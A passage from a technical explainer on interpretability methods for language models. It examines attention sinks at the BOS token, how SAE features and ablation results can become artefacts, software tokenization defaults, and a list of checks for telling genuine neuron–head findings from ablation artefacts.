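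The features themselves are affected too. Delisle and Tan ranked them by how much the model's loss rose when they set each one to zero. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features had no close match in an SAE trained with a different random seed. About 27 of 50 randomly chosen features would have had no match, so the features that seemed to matter most were less reproducible than average.

This happens because an SAE can build one long vector from many different combinations of features. Each training run finds its own combination, and its features also write in other directions, where they cancel one another out. Ablating one feature upsets this cancellation and harms the model. A large ablation effect can therefore reflect how one SAE happened to divide up the massive activation.

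Delisle and Tan address this by subtracting the dominant direction before training the SAE and adding it back when the SAE's output returns to the model. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 features that recurred across training runs rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Leaving out features that point partly in the dominant direction gave similar results without retraining.

Other SAE developers use simpler methods. Qwen Scope's developers removed activations with extreme lengths from the training data for its published SAEs. Delisle and Tan tried three length cutoffs, and each removed only about 0.8% of activations in the early and middle layers. The unexplained share outside the dominant direction was 92 to 220 times the overall unexplained share with those activations included, and almost equal to it without them. OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs instead rescale every activation, which has a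 similar effect.

Vector length can also mislead at ordinary positions. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) examined features that appeared in a standard SAE but not in one that ignores vector length. These features had 86% of their activations on the quarter of tokens with the longest vectors. Top-activating examples for such a feature would mostly show which tokens have long vectors.

Researchers who exclude position zero should leave BOS in the input and drop only the activation recorded at that position. Deleting BOS would put the first word at position zero and contaminate the data again, and the later activations would come from a model running without BOS.

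### Repeated words mistaken for a first token

An extreme value can also appear late in a text if one word repeats many times. Averaging identical vectors just gives the same vector, so the result resembles the unmixed attention output at position zero.

Yona and colleagues studied this as the cause of a known fault, in which a language model asked to repeat a word eventually produces unrelated text. They proved that as a word repeats after a fixed opening, the model's vector for the last copy approaches the vector it would compute if that word were alone, and so the first token. If a head spreads its attention evenly, a 10-token opening gets 2% of it after 500 repetitions and 1% after about 1,000.

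The number of times a word had to be repeated to create an attention sink ranged from 450 in Llama 1 7B to 4,000 in Llama 3 8B. The repeated words then had vectors about as long as BOS's and received a similar amount of attention.

To test the cause, Yona and colleagues looked for neurons that produce the long vector at BOS. In Llama 2 they found two in the second layer, including neuron 7890, which Li and colleagues also identified. Setting such sink neurons to zero shortened the vectors of both BOS and the repeated words, which shows that the same neurons produce both. In a milder repair, they held neuron 7890 at its ordinary level everywhere except position zero, and the model could then keep repeating a word. A version of this repair in three models changed scores on five standard benchmarks by less than two points.

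Tokens can show sink behaviour without exact repetition. In Llama 2, different heads in the first layer handle different groups of tokens, and a head can respond to two different tokens from its group as if one token had repeated. When Yona and colleagues ran the model on just "Sch" and "Com", both tokens had long vectors after the second layer's MLP, with lengths of 18.4 and 16.5. So putting a random token in front of a word does not always protect the word from sink behaviour. However, "Another", "bit" and "dust" produced no sinks in Llama 2, however often they repeated, and the paper doesn't explain why.

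These results matter for experiments that use repeated text to study induction. If a neuron in Llama 2 fires more strongly towards the end of a text that repeats one word a thousand times, it might be responding to the number of repetitions or to the false first token. The usual score for induction heads also fails on such a text. Each copy after the first follows another copy, so attention to any of them can count as a match. An idle head that attends to the false sinks could therefore look like an induction head. It would also look active because it would give BOS little attention.

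Stolfo and colleagues' experiments on neuron 11.2378 are probably safe from this problem. They repeated passages of 100 tokens twice, so a head that averages over this text still mixes many different vectors. They also used GPT-2, which Yona's proof doesn't cover because it applies only to models where position affects just the queries and keys, as in Llama.

### What the software puts at position zero

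Many of these errors start with a default setting that the researcher never chose. According to the TransformerLens documentation, the `prepend_bos` option adds BOS by default, except for the BLOOM family, and applies only when the input is a string. If a researcher passes token ids from Hugging Face's GPT-2 tokenizer, the library doesn't add BOS, so two lines of code in the same notebook can put different tokens at position zero.

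The documentation also states that GPT-2, unlike Meta's OPT models, was not trained with a BOS token. GPT-2's training data did contain its end-of-text marker, but never as a dedicated first token. This may be another reason a random first token works about as well as BOS in the unigram experiments. For GPT-2, adding BOS mainly keeps the first real word out of position zero.

Tokenizers also differ in how they handle BOS. According to the documentation for TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.utilities.tokenize_utils* module, some tokenizers, including Llama's, split text differently depending on whether BOS is added automatically or by hand. The fast version of the tokenizer for Microsoft's Phi models can't add BOS at all, according to a comment in the TransformerLens source code, so the library loads the slower one. The defaults above come from the documentation for HookedTransformer, the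 older way of loading models. Version 3.0 of TransformerLens recommends TransformerBridge instead, so anyone moving old code to it has to check the defaults again.

BOS can also end up in the middle of a text when a researcher tokenizes a prompt in two parts and the software adds BOS to each. TransformerLens warns against this and lists the automatic BOS setting as a likely cause of off-by-one errors when looking up a token's position. If the lookup counts a BOS that the model's input lacks, the researcher records the neuron one token too late. Cerebras, a maker of AI hardware, describes a similar problem in preparing training data for filling in missing passages. Its software splits each text into chunks and tokenizes them again, so it turns off the automatic BOS to keep extra copies out of the middle.

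An extra BOS in mid-text can act as a second sink, as Kiya and colleagues' swap experiment showed for Llama and Mistral. Two copies at the start are easier to overlook. They appear when a researcher types the BOS token at the front of a string and the tokenizer adds its own. In a model that detects position zero by unmixed attention, the second copy probably looks like a first token too, because it can attend only to itself and an identical token. Excluding position zero then removes only one copy. If both had an activation of 3,000 in the earlier example, the average over the remaining 127 positions would be 24.6, slightly worse than with one BOS and no exclusion.

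## Which checks separate a finding from an artefact?

A neuron's activation can change during a BOS ablation because the neuron depends on the head, or because the experiment disturbed the model in some other way. Eight checks help distinguish these two causes. The easiest check comes first, because a head that fails it needs a different ablation before the others are worth running.

| Step | Check | Error it catches |
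|---|---|---|
| 1 | Measure what the head writes when it attends only to BOS | The ablation adds a large signal instead of removing one |
| 2 | Repeat with mean and resample ablation | The result depends on the replacement |
| 3 | Choose baseline heads whose outputs the ablation moves equally far | The baseline heads were already idle |
| 4 | Raise the head's attention to BOS gradually | The effect appears only in an extreme state |
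| 5 | Hold the normalisation divisors at their original values | Rescaling looks like a signal from the head |
| 6 | Ablate one position at a time | Opposite effects cancel, or the effect comes from elsewhere in the text |
| 7 | Put another token at position zero | The result depends on the BOS embedding |
| 8 | Repeat on natural text | The result holds only for artificial inputs |

### What to put in place of the head's output

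The first check is to compare the length of $W_O v_{\text{BOS}}$ with the average length of the head's output on the same texts. A long vector is a concern even when its direct effect on the neuron is small, because it may also affect the neuron through later heads and MLPs.

The second check matters because an ablation can do damage in two ways, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Deletion removes information that the model was using. Spoofing inserts a value that later components treat as information, as when forcing head 1.2 of the docstring model to attend to BOS marks the wrong name. To keep spoofing low, Li and Janson search for the constant output that does the least harm:

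$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathcal{L}\big(M_a(x),\,M(x)\big)$$

Here $M(x)$ is the model's normal prediction on text $x$, $M_a(x)$ is its prediction with the component's output fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two predictions are.

Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the constant that raises the loss least. BOS ablation also replaces the output with a constant, so it must raise the same loss by at least as much. If BOS ablation raises the loss by 0.10 and optimal ablation raises it by 0.08, the other 0.02 comes from spoofing. This comparison can't rule out that a neuron responds to the BOS output without affecting the loss.

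Li and Janson compared the ablation methods on GPT-2 Small's name-completion task. Their reference was counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names, and so changes little else.

| Method | Loss increase under optimal ablation as a share of the increase under this method (median component) | Rank correlation with the reference |
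|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean ablation | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample ablation | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal ablation | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, the inserted value caused about two-thirds of the damage from mean ablation and almost nine-tenths of the damage from zero ablation. The low correlation for zero ablation means that this method also changes which components look important.

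*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) tests a further option, peak ablation, which sets each value to the one it takes most often. Its "neurons" are single entries of a head's output before multiplication by $W_O$, not MLP neurons. Mistral 7B normally predicts the next token correctly 60% of the time. With a random half of these entries ablated, accuracy was 51% with peak ablation, 50% with mean ablation and 48% with zero ablation, but only 18–27% with resampling. The ranking was different in RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, where ablating 90% of the entries left 11% accuracy with zero ablation and 6% with peak ablation.

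Resampling probably did so badly because the replacement values came from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text. Values from ordinary text might do less harm. If a head attends mainly to BOS at most positions, its most common output should be close to its BOS output, so peak ablation and BOS ablation should nearly agree. A large disagreement would suggest that the head does not attend to BOS by default.

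### States the model never enters

Several ablations can give the same result and still mislead if they all push the model into unusual states. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that three common types of intervention produce activations outside the natural distribution (*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*).

They also give a geometric reason. Suppose a model's normal states fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from the state (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre, even though each coordinate is within its normal range. Ablating one of several induction heads on repeated text can create the same kind of mixture.

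Grant and colleagues call such a departure harmless if it doesn't affect later computations, and "pernicious" if it activates pathways that the model doesn't normally use. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, tries to separate the two automatically. It flags a replaced activation if its Mahalanobis distance, which is scaled by the normal spread in each direction, exceeds 2. It then labels the activation pernicious if the intervention's effect is at least 10% of the original difference. A fixed threshold of 2 is doubtful for attention heads, because a GPT-2 Small head's output has 64 dimensions, and a typical point from a 64-dimensional normal distribution is about 8 from the centre on this scale.

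An intervention's distance from normal activations is also a poor guide to its mechanism. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added artificial pathways to four language models and kept them inactive on every test prompt. When an intervention produced the intended answer, they switched these pathways off to test whether the answer depended on them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", interventions that worked through an artificial pathway tended to lie closer to normal activations than genuine ones. Two common distance measures therefore did worse than guessing, giving the wrong-mechanism case the larger distance in only 21–46% of comparisons with a genuine one.

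Liu and Chen got better results by keeping later MLP neurons within the ranges they showed in normal runs with the same answer, then measuring how much of the decision disappeared. This test ranked the cases correctly 82–100% of the time when the artificial pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. In the three larger models, it was correct only 39–70% of the time when every neuron stayed in range and only their combination was abnormal.

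In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on out-of-range neurons. That is only partly reassuring, because the same check detected at most 2.6% of the artificial cases in which every neuron stayed in range. Liu and Chen did not test BOS ablation, but their range test is worth adding after the second check. It covers only MLP neurons at the final position, so it would miss an abnormal route through attention.

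### Equal baselines and gradual changes

For the third check, a useful measure of how far an ablation moves a head is

$$d = \operatorname{mean}_i\,\big\|h_i^{\text{BOS}} - h_i\big\|$$

computed on the same texts as the experiment.

If no baseline head moves as far as the head under study, a partial ablation can equalise them. Blending the two attention patterns gives

$$h_i(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,h_i + \alpha\,h_i^{\text{BOS}}$$

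which moves the output by $\alpha d$. In the earlier invented example, the ablation moved 0.9 of L5H1's attention and 0.15 of a baseline head's. If the distances have the same ratio, a one-sixth ablation of L5H1 is the fair comparison. Should that lower the neuron by 0.8, and a full ablation of the baseline head also lower it by 0.8, the two heads matter equally for the distance moved.

Another useful baseline is to add a random vector to the head's output, drawn from the 64-dimensional subspace the head can write to and with the same length $d$ as the change BOS ablation makes. If the neuron's activation falls as much as it did under BOS ablation, the neuron may be responding to the disturbance rather than to the loss of the head's signal.

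The fourth check is to raise $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in small steps. The head's output changes in proportion to $\alpha$, so any bend in the neuron's response must arise later in the model. A steady decline suggests that the neuron's response depends on the strength of the head's signal. If the neuron hardly changes until $\alpha = 0.95$ and then drops sharply, the result depends on a state that the head may rarely enter. It is best to record both the neuron's input and its activation, since the activation function can itself create a bend.

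### Normalisation, position and text

A researcher can hold the normalisation fixed by saving the divisors from the normal run and reusing them in the ablated run. For a neuron, this means the divisor before every block between the head and the neuron, not just the last one. If the effect survives, the head changed a signal the neuron depends on. If it disappears, the head acted by rescaling other signals, which may still be a real mechanism. Reusing the divisors creates an unnatural run, so the report should include the results with and without the fixed normalisation.

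Another test is to compare the GPT-2 models with fixed divisors to control models that Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned for equally long with LayerNorm left in place. The small versions had similar losses on web text, 3.08 and 3.01. An effect that appears in both versions can't be due to rescaling alone. If an entropy neuron's effect is missing with fixed divisors, the result is ambiguous, because the neuron has no use in such a model and may have changed during fine-tuning. Baroni and colleagues also penalised differences in the residual stream's spread between positions, including position zero. This may have altered the BOS state, so anyone ablating BOS in these models has to repeat the checks, starting with the first.

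Ablating the head's output at one position at a time shows whether the neuron depends on what the head writes at the neuron's own position or at an earlier one. In the second case, later heads carry the information forward to the neuron's position. Averages over tokens can also hide differences between them. In Pythia-410M, Rushing and Nanda found heads whose direct contribution to a token's score had no clear relation to the change in score after ablation.

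The seventh check is to replace BOS with a full stop or an unrelated word while still sending the head's attention to position zero. The result should hardly change in GPT-2. In Mistral, whose sink depends on the BOS token, a changed result may only mean that the replacement removed the sink.

Stolfo and colleagues did not use natural text to test which heads activate neuron 11.2378, and their six-token natural repeats would give a head that responds mainly to long matches, like L5H1, little chance to show an effect. Longer repeats, such as song choruses, legal boilerplate and licence notices in code, would make a fairer test.

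### Testing neuron 11.2378 again

The claim that neuron 11.2378 responds to repetition detected by induction heads has three parts: L5H1 helps to activate the neuron, heads that don't perform induction have much less effect, and the signal concerns repetition rather than particular words. In the original experiment, making L5H1 attend to BOS lowered the neuron's activation from about 9 to about 4. The table sets out what a new experiment should find on repeated text. The thresholds are a matter of judgement, but a researcher should fix them before looking at the results.

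| Test | Would support the claim | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Replace L5H1's output with its average on non-repeating text, or with its output on one such text | Activation falls below 5 | Activation stays above 7 |
| Replace L5H1's output with its output on a different repeated passage | Activation stays above 7 | Activation falls below 5 |
| Ablate non-induction heads that move as far as L5H1 | Activation drops by less than 1 | Activation drops by more than 2.5 |
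| Raise L5H1's attention to BOS gradually | The neuron's input falls steadily | The input changes only near full ablation |
| Hold the divisors fixed, then separately keep later neurons in their normal ranges | Most of the drop remains each time | Most of the drop disappears in either test |
| Ablate L5H1 at single positions | The drop is largest where L5H1 has found a long match | The drop is just as large where it has found none |
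| Replace BOS with another token | The drop is about the same | The drop disappears although the sink remains |
| Shuffle the words of the second copy | The neuron fires much less than on an exact repeat | The neuron fires about as strongly |
| Ablate L5H1 on long natural repeats | Activation drops more than with matched baseline heads | Activation drops no more than with them |

The two replacement tests should give opposite results, which a general disturbance would be unlikely to produce. L5H1's output on another repeated passage should still signal that text is repeating, although it carries information about the wrong words. Substituting that output should therefore keep the neuron active if the neuron responds to repetition in general. When Stolfo and colleagues ran this test with an averaged output, the activation was about 8. An average may be unlike anything the head normally writes,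 and using real outputs would avoid that problem.

Matched baselines are the most important check, because the original baselines may have been inactive. If the matched baselines lower the neuron's activation as much as L5H1 does, the first part of the claim still holds but the second does not.

The shuffled text helps distinguish heads that respond to repeated sequences from heads that respond to repeated words. It contains the same words as the exact repeat, so duplicate-token heads still respond, but it has no long matches. A weaker induction head may also respond to the shuffled text, because a match of just one token may be enough. Comparing a head's activation on the two texts is therefore more informative than measuring it on the shuffled text alone.

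### Models whose heads can rest without BOS

All of these checks assume that a head attends to BOS when it is inactive. Some newer designs let a head be inactive in another way, and the equivalent of BOS ablation is to put the head into that state.

| Design | How a head can rest | Equivalent intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Standard softmax | It attends to BOS | Send all its attention to BOS |
| Gated attention | It closes a gate on its output | Set the gate to the values it takes when the head is idle |
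| Learned sink logit | It gives its attention to an entry with no value vector | Set the head's output to zero |
| Sparsified attention | It closes its connections to all tokens | Close every connection at the chosen positions |

OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in 2025, use a learned sink logit. Each head has a learned number $c$ in the denominator of its softmax:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{c} + \sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

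where $s_{ij}$ is the usual attention score. With $c = 8$, this entry takes the same 96.8% of an idle head's attention as BOS did in the earlier softmax example, but it contributes nothing to the output. Zero ablation, which can be so unnatural in GPT-2, is here the limit of the head's normal resting state. A head could still use the first token as well, so both shares need measuring.

In gated attention, forcing a head to attend to BOS leaves its gate open. The BOS value vector may also be large, because a head that can close its gate has less need for a small one. The strength of the attention sink also depends on whether heads share a gate. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) quotes measurements by Qiu and colleagues in a 15-billion-parameter model. Average attention to the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%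 when each head had its own gate, but only to 30.1% when heads shared one, probably because a shared gate can't switch off one head while another is working.

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, instead fine-tuned GPT-2 to use as few attention connections as possible. A learned mask, applied after the softmax, keeps or removes each connection. The mask kept only 0.22% of them, while the loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. In a 64-token text, that is at most about nine connections per head. Attention to BOS occurred mainly in the first three layers and was close to zero from layer 5 onward.

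Forcing a later head in this model to attend to BOS would restore a connection that training had removed. But BOS may still affect that head, because the softmax comes before the mask, so BOS could take a share of the attention that the mask then discards, leaving less for other tokens. Results from the sparsified model don't carry over directly to the original. Draye and colleagues found that the most important heads for two tasks overlapped by only about 40–50% between the models.

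Even if a design lets a head stay inactive without attending to BOS, a trained model may not use that option. Rizwan and colleagues compared four kinds of model, each with about a million parameters and trained with three random seeds. The hybrid models replace six of their eight attention layers with linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size running summary instead of attending to individual positions. Attention residuals replace the residual stream's plain sum with a learned mixture of earlier outputs.

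| Model | Average attention to the first token | Average largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard softmax | 31.6% | 74.9 |
| Standard softmax, trained only on the final answer | 4.9% | 26.2 |
| Softmax with gates | 26.1% | 36.2 |
| Hybrid | 18.3% | 97.9 |
| Hybrid with attention residuals | 20.2% | 38.9 |

The gates' effect on the sink was inconclusive, since sink figures for the three standard models alone ranged from 8.9% to 45.5%. The gates were open too far to replace the sink, averaging 0.686 compared with 0.116 in Qiu's much larger model. The hybrid models never learned the retrieval task, so their lower sink figures are hard to interpret. Gates and attention residuals each at least halved the largest activations without clearly reducing the sink, which again separates large activations from the sink.

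The clearest result came from training the models to predict only the final answer, which removed most of the sink. This fits the view that inactive heads direct their attention to the sink. Rizwan and colleagues conclude that the training objective produces the sink, not the architecture. Their evidence that the objective matters is stronger than their evidence that the architecture doesn't, because the comparison of architectures was too noisy to rule out an effect. Their longest test was 768 tokens, so the question about a million tokens remains open.

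For an ablation, the gate values matter more than whether the model has gates. In a model like Rizwan's, where the gates are mostly open and a quarter of the attention goes to the first token, many heads may still attend to BOS by default. Closing their gates could then be the less natural intervention.
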